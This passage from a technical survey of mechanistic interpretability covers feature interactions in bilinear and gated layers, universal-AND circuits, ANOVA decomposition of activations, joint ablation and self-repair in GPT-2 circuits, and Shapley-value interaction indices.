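$$(W+w_i+w_j)(V+v_i+v_j)-(W+w_i)(V+v_i)-(W+w_j)(V+v_j)+WV = w_iv_j+w_jv_i.$$

$W$ and $V$ cancel, so the interaction is the same in every context and there are no terms above order two. Anyone who knows the feature directions can compute the interaction from the weights without running the model. The effect of a single feature still depends on which others are present, as in the product of a query and a key.

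In a SwiGLU unit, the interaction between two features also depends on the other features. Suppose that feature $i$ adds 1 to the gate, feature $j$ adds 1 to the other factor, and all other features together add $g$ to the gate. A bilinear unit would give an interaction of 1, the product of the two weights. SwiGLU gives $\text{Swish}(g+1)-\text{Swish}(g)$, which is 1.04 for $g=4$, 0.73 for $g=0$ and −0.07 for $g=-4$. The product of the weights is therefore a good estimate when $g$ is large and positive, but it can have the wrong sign when $g$ is strongly negative.

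The same holds for gates that use ReLU, except that they switch sharply. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) describes a layer of such units as piecewise quadratic. As long as no gate opens or closes, the bilinear formula is exact for the open units. An ordinary ReLU layer is piecewise linear, so it has interactions only when a change of input crosses from one piece to another.

The weights of ordinary gated units are still informative. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the two directions that each neuron reads with the direction it writes, in 12 language models. What they call a conditional enrichment neuron reads and writes roughly the same direction but has an unrelated gate direction. Such a neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only when the model is predicting a verb. The weights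 reveal this interaction, but not its strength on a given input. They also found many "double checking" neurons, whose two reading directions are nearly orthogonal but seem to represent the same concept, so nearly orthogonal reading directions do not always indicate an AND of two different concepts.

### What bilinear layers make readable

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained image classifiers and language models with bilinear layers in order to read interactions from the weights. For a chosen output direction, they add up the products $w_iv_j$ over all neurons and make the result symmetric. This gives a matrix $Q$ with an entry for each pair of inputs, and the output is $x^\top Qx$. (An entry is half the interaction, because each pair appears twice.) Splitting $Q$ into eigenvectors $q_k$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$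 turns the output into

$$x^\top Qx=\sum_k \lambda_k\,(q_k\cdot x)^2.$$

The eigenvectors have no cross terms, so the output is a sum over them, though not over features. A product of two features becomes a difference of two squares, $xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$, with one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

This pattern appears in a six-layer model trained on short children's stories. One output feature promotes positive words such as "good" after a negation. Input features for negations such as "not" interact strongly and positively with input features that promote negative words to activate it, but neither kind has much effect alone. The two largest eigenvalues of the feature's interaction matrix, by magnitude, are 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their squared terms, which have opposite signs, cancel. Adding a negation strongly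 activates the positive eigenvector. These two eigenvectors predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. In three bilinear language models, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most output features with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. The method needs meaningful output directions to start from, and in deep models these came from sparse autoencoders, which depend on a dataset. An eigenvector also may not stand for a single concept, especially when many eigenvalues are large.

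Models with bilinear layers perform nearly as well as models with SwiGLU. They reached the same loss when trained for the same amount of time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation function for gated layers that is meant to close this gap while keeping the weights interpretable.

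A network of $L$ stacked bilinear layers computes polynomials of degree up to $2^L$, so three layers can produce interactions among eight inputs. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) examined a three-layer network trained to recognise house numbers in photographs. Its accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network and 23% for a linear one. In the first two layers, about 90% of the norm of the interaction matrices came from products with a constant, which are linear terms. Most of the real interactions were in the last layer. An additive model would therefore describe the early layers well but fail for the whole network.

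Reading the weights also covers input combinations missing from the test set. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, extended the approach to attention by replacing the softmax with a product of two linear attention patterns. Their similarity measure compares the functions of two such networks using only the weights. They trained a house-number classifier to answer "9" for any image with a small black diamond in the corner. Comparing outputs on clean images missed the change, but the weight-based measure detected it and traced it to the "9" output. They say ordinary networks do not appear to allow a practical measure of this kind.

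One can instead approximate ordinary layers with polynomials. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived the linear and quadratic functions that best fit a ReLU or gated layer when its inputs follow a normal distribution. In a one-layer ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the linear fit worsened sharply while the quadratic fit barely changed, which suggests the network was learning pairwise interactions at that stage.

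The linear part still mattered a great deal. When Belrose and Rigg edited the images to remove the ten directions that the linear fit uses, the original network's accuracy fell nearly to chance, although people could still read the digits. As with random ablations, the variance explained depends on the inputs, which here were artificial samples that imitate the digits. A quadratic fit may do worse on inputs that differ greatly from these samples.

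A related approach puts the products into the interpretability tool rather than the model. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that a standard sparse autoencoder, which only adds features up, cannot distinguish a compound concept from its parts merely occurring together. PolySAE, which the paper also covers, includes products of features for this reason, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses quadratic features throughout.

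### Computing every AND with few neurons

So far each AND had its own unit. Hänni and colleagues, who include Vaintrob, asked how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ inputs, a task they call universal AND. With one ReLU unit per pair, the answer is $m(m-1)/2$, or 4,950 for 100 inputs. They showed that far fewer are enough for large $m$, provided that at most $s$ inputs are on at once and $s$ is small. The construction has two steps:

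1. Connect each neuron to a random selection of inputs, each with probability $p$. Every connection has weight 1 and every neuron has a bias of −1.
2. To read off the AND of two inputs, average the outputs of all neurons that are connected to both.

With 2,000 neurons and $p=0.1$, for example, about 20 neurons are connected to any given pair. If nothing else is on, each of them computes the AND exactly. But if another active input is also connected to a neuron, it cancels the bias and turns that neuron into a sum, which contributes no interaction. With $r$ other inputs on, the fraction of the neurons that remain ANDs is on average $(1-p)^r$, so that is also the average interaction. For $p=0.1$, the expected values of the readout are:

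| Other inputs on | Neither of the pair | One of the pair | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0.04 |

The inputs have to be sparse because the layer becomes almost perfectly additive and no longer computes the AND when 30 other inputs are on.

A smaller $p$ reduces the interference but leaves fewer neurons per pair to average over. Hänni and colleagues set $p=\log^2 m/\sqrt d$ for a layer of $d$ neurons, which leaves about $\log^4 m$ neurons for each pair. For fixed $s$, the error is then at most a constant times $\log^4 m/\sqrt d$. Keeping it below $\varepsilon$ takes a number of neurons proportional to $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$, which eventually grows far more slowly than the number of pairs but is still large at practical sizes. For $m=100$, $\log^8 m$ is about 200,000, so the bound falls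 below one neuron per pair only when there are many more inputs.

The inputs can also be in superposition, where the layer receives more features than it has dimensions, stored as nearly orthogonal directions. The number of neurons then grows roughly as $\sqrt m$. Hänni and colleagues extend the construction to deep circuits of logical operations by adding layers that reduce the noise.

No training is needed for a weaker version of this. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights also contains every pairwise AND. The readout adds the neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. Other logical functions then come almost for free. The exclusive or, for instance, is

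$$x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2 = x_1+x_2-2\,(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2),$$

so a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on activations) can read it wherever it can read both inputs and their AND. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain an observation by Samuel Marks, who found that probes could recover XORs of arbitrary concepts from language models. If so, a successful probe for an interaction is poor evidence that the model computes it for a purpose.

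### What trained networks learn instead

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on universal AND. The standard setting had 100 inputs with exactly three on, 1,000 ReLU neurons and a linear readout. The networks learned a different solution from Hänni and colleagues' construction, in which most weights are zero. Every neuron in the trained networks weighted every input by one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no discernible pattern.

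For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four classes. The outputs below use a bias of 0.05 and leave out the third active input, which acts as noise.

| Weights on the pair | Share of neurons | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.10, 0.10 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B1: 0.10, −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
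| B2: −0.25, 0.10 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |
| C: −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.05 |

The combination $4(A+C-B_1-B_2)$ of the classes' average outputs equals 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the four input pairs, which is the AND. Class A neurons, which have positive weights on both inputs, only compute a sum in this simplified picture, so the whole interaction comes from the classes with a negative weight. A different readout of the same neurons, $\tfrac{20}{3}(B_1+B_2-2C)$, gives the XOR.

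Each neuron belongs to some class for every pair, so it contributes to all 4,950 outputs. Training did not produce separate circuits even when the network had enough neurons to give each pair its own. A search for a single neuron that computes a given AND would therefore find nothing, and ablating any one neuron would change every AND slightly. The readout is still exactly additive over neurons, as in the modular-addition network.

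Newgas also explains why training might produce the dense solution rather than the sparse one. The dense solution's error has a variance of roughly $s^2/d$, because the readout can average over all the neurons. The sparse construction uses only the few neurons connected to both inputs, so its variance falls more slowly with network size, roughly as $s/(\sqrt d\,\log^2 m)$. The same approximate calculation shows that the dense solution's error grows faster as more inputs are on. Once about ten of the 100 inputs were on, training began to produce other solutions, particularly in networks with at most 100 neurons. Some of these output about $0.4(x_1+x_2)$, which has no interaction term.

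These are toy networks with independent binary inputs, and Newgas gave rare cases more weight in the loss so that the networks could not reach a low loss without handling them correctly. We don't yet know whether language models contain similar circuits. If they do, researchers will have to look for interactions across the whole layer's activations rather than in individual neurons.

### Splitting activations into main effects and interactions

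Analysis of variance does this by varying the inputs in a controlled way. Suppose that a prompt has three slots A, B and C, and that $\phi(A,B,C)$ is the activation vector at some layer. Record it for every combination of values, then compute:

1. the overall mean, $\mu$;
2. a main effect for each slot, such as $h_A$, which is the average activation for that value of A minus $\mu$;
3. a term for each pair, such as $h_{AB}$, which is the average for those values of A and B minus $\mu$, $h_A$ and $h_B$;
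4. the three-way term $h_{ABC}$, which is whatever remains.

The terms add up exactly to the original activation, and their squared lengths divide up the variance, as in the calculation for random ablations.

Researchers can test what an account with only the mean and the main effects misses by subtracting one interaction term from the activation, running the rest of the model, and measuring how often it still answers correctly.

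Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with months in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. Each prompt contains a period from month A to month B, such as January to March, and the model has to complete an equally long period that starts in month C, such as May. To do this, it has to find the difference $B-A$ and add it to C, counting in a cycle of 12. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token for all $12^3=1{,}728$ combinations, with ten versions of the surrounding text. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, had the right month among its top three predictions 85.4% of the time.

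The difference $B-A$ cannot appear in a main effect, because every difference is equally common for each value of A. If the model represents it at all, it has to be in the AB term. Likewise, the answer $C+B-A$ can only be in the three-way term. Arora and colleagues found both, at different depths:

| Term | Effect of removing it | Effect of keeping only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|
| AB | largest drop around layers 15–17 | accuracy holds until about layer 17, then drops |
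| ABC | sharp drop from about layer 18 | accuracy exceeds that of the intact model from about layer 18 |
| BC or CA | little change at any layer | sharp drop from layer 14 or 15 |

The model therefore seems to work out the length of the period first and the answer a few layers later. Removing the AB term at layer 15 also prevented the ABC term from forming, as expected if the answer depends on the length. Swapping the average vector for one length with that for another shifted the predicted month accordingly, and this worked best between layers 15 and 17. From layer 18 on, the same kind of swap worked with vectors for the answer.

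The results for early layers are harder to interpret because an intervention at the last token leaves the months intact at their own positions, where later layers can read them again. Arora and colleagues therefore compared each result with runs that kept only the mean, to measure how much the model can recover from those positions.

At the later layers, none of the main effects was necessary. The model did better with only the mean and the three-way term than with its full activations, so an additive account would have kept the unhelpful main effects and discarded the useful three-way term. However, an interaction term can have clear structure and still contribute little. The BC and CA terms were also neatly organised by the differences between their months, yet removing them hardly mattered. Control experiments suggest that such structure can arise merely because the words appear together,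 though this was not true of the three-way term.

The pattern also held for weekdays, hours and musical notes, and in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, although the transition was more gradual in the Gemma models. AB terms taken from prompts about hours even worked in prompts about months. However, all of these tasks have a definite arithmetic answer, and the number of prompts needed grows quickly. Adding a fourth month would require 20,736 prompts for each version of the text.

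### Interactions that the task does not require

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (*Everyone Was Right*, 2026) used the same decomposition with two factors, a word and its grammatical class, to study where interactions come from. They started with artificial languages in which next-token scores are a weighted sum of effects of the word, its class, the combination of the two, and the context. They then trained small networks with one hidden layer to predict the next token from separate embeddings of the word, class and context.

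If the hidden layer is linear, its activation is the sum of one vector for the word, one for the class and one for the context, so it cannot represent an interaction at any width. ReLU networks can, and wider ones represented more of the language's interaction. ReLU networks also tended to form a small interaction when the language had none. In the widest networks, the median share of the word-and-class variation due to this interaction was 0.56%, but across runs without a planted interaction it was statistically detectable 45% of the time, against the 5% expected by chance. An interaction in the activations can therefore be a side effect of the nonlinearity.

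The interaction was larger in pretrained language models. Houghton and colleagues studied six models from two families, using 78 English words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk". The interaction was almost absent in the embeddings and grew with depth, reaching 10% to 24% of the word-and-class variation. For nouns used as subjects or objects, it reached 5% to 9%. As a share of all variation between tokens, including context, the interaction was only 2% to 8%.

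After Houghton and colleagues removed each word's average and the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, a probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90% to 94% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. So these models' representation of "walk" as a verb contains more than the sum of a part for "walk" and a part for "verb". This evidence comes from probes, and the researchers did not test whether removing the interaction changes the models' predictions.

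## Measuring interactions by removing components together

Weights show which parts could interact, and probes show what a layer encodes. To find out whether one part's effect on the output depends on another, researchers have to remove them separately and together. For a pair, this takes four runs on the same prompt (intact, without each component, and without both). If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the losses from removing each component alone and $L_{AB}$ is the loss from removing both, the interaction equals

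$$L_A + L_B - L_{AB}.$$

Synergy thus means that the single losses add up to more than the joint loss, and redundancy that they add up to less.

### Running the test

All four runs need the same ablation rule and the same output scale, such as the logit difference between the same two answers. Some studies divide the interaction by the sum of the single losses, but this ratio becomes unstable when those losses are close to zero or have opposite signs.

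The interaction is best computed on each prompt and then averaged. If the errors of the four averages were independent, the interaction would have twice the standard error of a single run's average. Using the same prompts for all four runs cancels much of this noise. Resampling the prompts then gives a confidence interval. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, resample whole templates instead, because prompts built from one template resemble each other. They note that such intervals describe variation between prompts, not between separately trained models.

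Testing every pair among $n$ components takes $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$ runs per prompt. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing all 10,296 pairs takes 10,441 runs per prompt. Even if no heads interacted, about 515 of those pairs would have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. Anyone who searches for the largest interactions therefore has to measure them again on new prompts. Gupta and colleagues chose their heads on 1,000 prompts and ran their main tests on 2,000 others.

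A joint ablation also needs a random control set, because removing many heads at once can damage a network for reasons unrelated to the heads' roles. A strict control matches the tested set in size, layers, and amount of damage.

### The indirect-object circuit

Most of the evidence on joint ablation comes from the name-completion task mentioned earlier. In a sentence about Mary and John that ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should name the indirect object, Mary, and not repeat John. The margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task in 2023, and they removed whole groups of heads as well as single ones. Their circuit has 26 heads:

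| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record which token came before each position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that record to detect that a name has appeared before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect the repeated name directly |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer later heads away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the other name and raise its logit |
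| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of that name |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Matter more once the name movers are gone |

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much the name movers and their backups depend on each other. It ablates a head by replacing its output with zeros. With no heads ablated, the margin is 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
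| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each of the two groups looks nearly additive by itself, as a random set of heads does, and neither seems to matter much. The redundancy is between the groups. If we treat each group as one component, their interaction is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72.

Direct logit attribution shows which heads maintain the margin after the name movers are removed. In the intact model, the name movers contribute 2.52 to the margin, the backups 0.57, and all other heads together −0.77. After the removal, the backups contribute 1.68 and the other heads +0.39. The backups thus replace about 1.1 of the missing 2.5, and the other heads replace about 1.2, which is half of the recovery. Part of the change in the other heads may be suppression that has stopped, as discussed below.

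### Scoring a head by how much its effect grows

The study's method, CoAx (conditional co-ablation), looks for backups without testing every pair. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. Let $\delta_u$ be the change in all the logits from removing head $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta_{u|S}$ the change from removing it when $S$ is already gone. The score is

$$\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u),$$

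where $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. If $u$ does not interact with $S$, the two changes are identical and the score is zero. The difference $\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u$ combines all the interactions, of every order, between $u$ and members of $S$.

With 141 candidate heads, this takes 283 runs per prompt. Measuring each candidate's interaction with each name mover separately takes 567 runs and leaves out interactions among three or more heads.

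The study measures success by the probability that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.941 for CoAx, 0.603 for single ablation, and 0.758 for a score that uses only $\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S})$. The version limited to pairs reached 0.927, so higher-order interactions contributed little here. Still, only four of CoAx's top eight heads were documented backups, because other heads far outnumber backups.

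The comparison is also somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads then had an effect, so a similar method should find the same heads. The researchers therefore built a second list without removing anything. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy it, but contribute little in the intact model. On this list, CoAx scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

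The results beyond this circuit are weaker. On twelve combinations of prompts and primary sets, the researchers compared the CoAx scores with how much each head contributed to the recovery. The correlation was positive in eleven cases but averaged only 0.12. They also used CoAx to choose ten further heads to remove along with the main induction heads in eight other language models. In every model, removing these heads did more damage than removing random ones, but a gradient method that uses only the intact model did about as well on average.

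### The interaction inside a single patch

An interaction can be present even when only one component changes. In activation patching, each prompt has a corrupted partner, and the experimenter copies a component's output from one run to the other. Copying from the corrupted run into the normal run shows how much the margin falls, and copying the other way shows how much it rises.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the two results differ by exactly the interaction between the component and the rest of the model:

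$$\text{fall in the normal run} = \text{rise in the corrupted run} + \text{interaction}.$$

They call the rise the pure effect because everything that bypasses the component stays corrupted. The proof is simple algebra on the four runs, in which the component and everything else are each either normal or corrupted. Most studies report only the fall and treat it as the component's own contribution.

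Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these quantities for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 indirect-object prompts. The corrupted versions used other names, none of which repeated. (In "L9H9", the numbers are the layer and the head, counted from 0.)

| Head | Group | Pure effect | Interaction | Fall in the normal run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L10H10 | backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
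| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads but ranks twelfth by its effect in the normal run. L5H5 ranks nineteenth by pure effect but second in the normal run. It has almost no effect in the corrupted run because its output is only useful to later heads that are also processing the original names. Neither ranking is more correct, since ranking by the effect in the normal run misses heads that others can replace, and ranking by the pure effect misses heads that depend on others.

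### When the interaction is small

The size of the interaction depends on the prompts as well as the network. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{interaction}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert H\rVert.$$

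The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream and measures the curvature of the later computation. $\bar H$ is the average of $H$ over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the later layers are linear in that region or if either change is zero.

In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between heads' pure effects and their effects in the normal run was 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used new names without repetition. The lowest correlations were in larger models, at 0.15 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for a task about comparing years in GPT-2 XL.

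A small interaction may therefore only mean that the corrupted prompt was too similar to the original. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in the prompt, so the outputs of the heads that detect repetition change little. With this corruption, none of the four induction heads would be among the 26 heads with the largest effects in the normal run.

Artificial test networks can be misleading in the same way. Researchers often check their methods on transformers compiled from short programs, where the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs. A method that assumes additivity could therefore pass on most of these networks and still fail on a trained one.

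### What the sign shows

Serial composition usually gives a positive interaction, as in the earlier induction example. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the heads that detect repetition. Every interaction was positive, up to 0.503 for L8H6 and L5H5. (Their formula for pairs has the opposite sign, so the pair values here are reversed.)

Backup heads interact negatively with the heads they back up. For example, removing L10H2 lowers performance by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name mover heads have been removed, so the interaction is 0.05 − 0.31 = −0.26.

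Joint ablation also revealed previously undocumented overlap between layers in another GPT-2 circuit. This circuit completes prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer endings above 32. Earlier work had described the first few feed-forward layers as a chain in which most layers rely on the ones before. Removing MLP 1 alone lowered the preference for later years by 0.374 logits, and removing MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than 0.891, the sum of the two separate effects, so the interaction is −0.216. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the two layers' functions overlap. MLP 2 also had a negative interaction with MLP 3, while MLP 0 had positive interactions with MLPs 1, 2 and 3, as expected in a chain.

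Besides backups, suppression can also cause a negative interaction, as with tokens that compete for attention. The negative name mover L10H7 lowers the margin partly by relying on L8H6, which it could never replace. Removing L10H7 raises the margin by 1.25 when L8H6 is present, but by only 0.62 when L8H6 has been removed. Their interaction is therefore −0.63, larger in magnitude than that of any backup with the name movers.

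Some heads change from harmful to helpful when other heads are removed. The backup head L11H2 lowers the margin by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 after the name movers are removed. The 118 heads outside the circuit do the reverse. Removing them lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone. As a result, removing all 144 heads lowers the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from removing just the 26 in the circuit. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is +2.52. This counts as synergy, but when the circuit is missing, the other heads push towards the wrong name rather than just ceasing to help.

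Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, looked for a rule that would predict the sign of the interaction from the single effects and found none. For parts in different layers, the interaction depends on which directions of the first part's output reach the second and how the second responds to them. Neither the sum nor the product of the two single effects contains this information.

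Khemais also measured how interactions combine when an ablation covers several layers. In five small transformers trained on a lookup task, he compared the true result with a prediction that subtracts each removed part's original contribution. He split the prediction's error into a sum of terms that arise from each edited layer on its own and a remainder that arises between layers. The median size was 0.31 logits for the within-layer sum, 0.59 for the remainder and 0.30 for the total error. The total was smaller than the remainder because the two parts often partly cancelled, so the total error can be small even when the interactions are large.

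Khemais measured the interaction between one attention head and one feed-forward layer in each of three examples of the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The size of the interaction was 7%, 12% and 33% of the summed sizes of the two single effects. The circuits in two other examples had no feed-forward layer to test.

### How self-repair works

When the rest of a network makes up for a removed component, researchers call it self-repair. The backup heads are one example. McGrath and colleagues reported another early one in 2023, when they found that ablating an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model caused later layers to compensate. They named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded in 2024 that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They attributed part of it to layer normalisation and part to neurons that normally counteract an earlier head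 and do so less when it is removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one mechanism after all, and that it is already at work in the intact model. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct answer. Every statement had a partner with the opposite truth value, so the researchers could move these core neurons gradually from their normal activation (a dose $\lambda$ of 1) to the partner's activation (a dose of −1). They measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the answer at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

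$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures the interaction between the unit and the core. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the unit contributes more as the core's signal weakens. The proportion may not generalise, since the researchers chose units that write words related to truth or falsity. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, whereas a backup that stays inactive until the core fails would not follow a line.

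*Conditional Co-Ablation* found a similar pattern when it weakened the name movers in steps of 25%. The size of the backups' outputs rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%, almost in proportion to the weakening. Both results suggest that self-repair is the same dependence that operates in the intact model, rather than a separate response to damage. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small directly. Seven of the ten circuit heads that their intervention could reach followed the straight line, all with negative slopes.

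Gupta and colleagues separated these responses on the indirect-object task. They compared the contribution that the removed heads wrote directly to the margin with the actual loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{removed contribution} - \text{released suppression} - \text{backup response} - \text{change in normalisation}.$$

Released suppression occurs when heads that normally lower the logit of the predicted name have less to act on after the removal, and so lower it less. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the recovery was 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from released suppression, 0.51 from the backup response and 0.14 from normalisation.

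The recovery was much weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues removed heads with similar total contributions from six Pythia models, and then repeated the removal while holding selected other heads at their intact outputs. The results for the smallest and largest models, in logits, were:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Loss when other heads can respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
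| Loss with backups held | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Loss with backups and suppression heads held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The small model recovered completely, mostly because suppression stopped. The large model had little suppression to stop, but its backups still prevented 0.30 logits of damage, even though the remaining heads' contributions to the margin changed by a net of only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes may cancel, but they did not test this. Their results also matter for model compression. When they reduced the weights of the same kind of heads to 4-bit precision, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest.

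### Could ablation itself create the interaction?

Ablation can put a network into a state it would never reach on normal text. Later layers might then respond to the disturbance in general rather than to the loss of a particular component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this by choosing, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in effect on the margin and output probabilities. With these as the primary sets, CoAx scored 0.40 at ranking the backups, which is below chance. So the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

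The backups' response also affects the output. With the name movers removed, holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Neither result shows that the backups ever take over on normal text, where the name movers do not fail. The straight lines Ahmad and colleagues found are better evidence about normal text, because their doses from 1 to −1 keep the core neurons within the range of their natural activations.

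Layer normalisation offers a simpler explanation for self-repair, but it accounts for only a small part of it in these experiments. Removing a component rescales every other contribution, even if no head changes what it does. To test the effect of this rescaling, *Conditional Co-Ablation* recorded the divisors at every normalisation step in the intact model and reused them during the ablations. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero, so the recovery score rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response on their true-or-false task to rescaling. In GPT-2 XL, normalisation accounted for about 14% of the recovery described above.

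The type of ablation affects the numbers more. Ahmad and colleagues point out that replacing an activation with zero or an average moves it by a different amount on every prompt, and the experimenter doesn't choose this amount. The measured interaction changes with it. In the task about years, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an interaction of −0.134 between MLP 2 and MLP 3 when they used average outputs, and −0.087 when they used outputs from a corrupted prompt. For each of the six pairs of early layers, the interaction had the same sign with both methods.

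The choice of replacement rule affects whether the backup heads show much redundancy. Wang and colleagues described four of the eight as behaving like name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with those from prompts with other names, three of these four had interactions with the name movers of at most 0.02 in size. Yet CoAx ranked the eight backup heads well under all four replacement rules tested, with scores from 0.941 to 0.974. One rule was a form of resampling, but it drew outputs from random positions in other indirect-object prompts, not from a matched prompt without a repeated name. A ranking can also stay accurate when the effects are small. Important pairs are worth measuring under at least two replacement rules.

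## Choosing an interaction index

The Möbius interactions of a network with $n$ parts reproduce every ablation exactly, but there are $2^n$ of them. For 20 parts, that is more than a million numbers, compared with 211 for a shorter explanation made up of a constant, a score for each part and a score for each pair. Dropping the Möbius terms above order two can remove the entire effect. If the output is 1 when three parts are all present and 0 otherwise, every term of order one and two is zero, so the shorter explanation would show no effect from the parts. An interaction index avoids this by including the higher-order terms in the lower-order scores. Common indices do this differently, so they can give the same pair of parts different scores and even different signs.

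### How the Shapley value hides an interaction

The simplest case keeps only one score per part. Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for it in 1953, for games in which players form coalitions and share a payoff. Here the players are the parts and the payoff is the output. Start with no parts, add them in a random order, and record how much the output changes when part $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average change over all orders:

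$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus i}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(T\cup i)-f(T)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sums of their scores.
- Dummy: a part that never changes the output scores zero.
- Symmetry: two parts with the same effect in every context score the same.
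- Efficiency: the scores add up to $f(N)-f(\emptyset)$.

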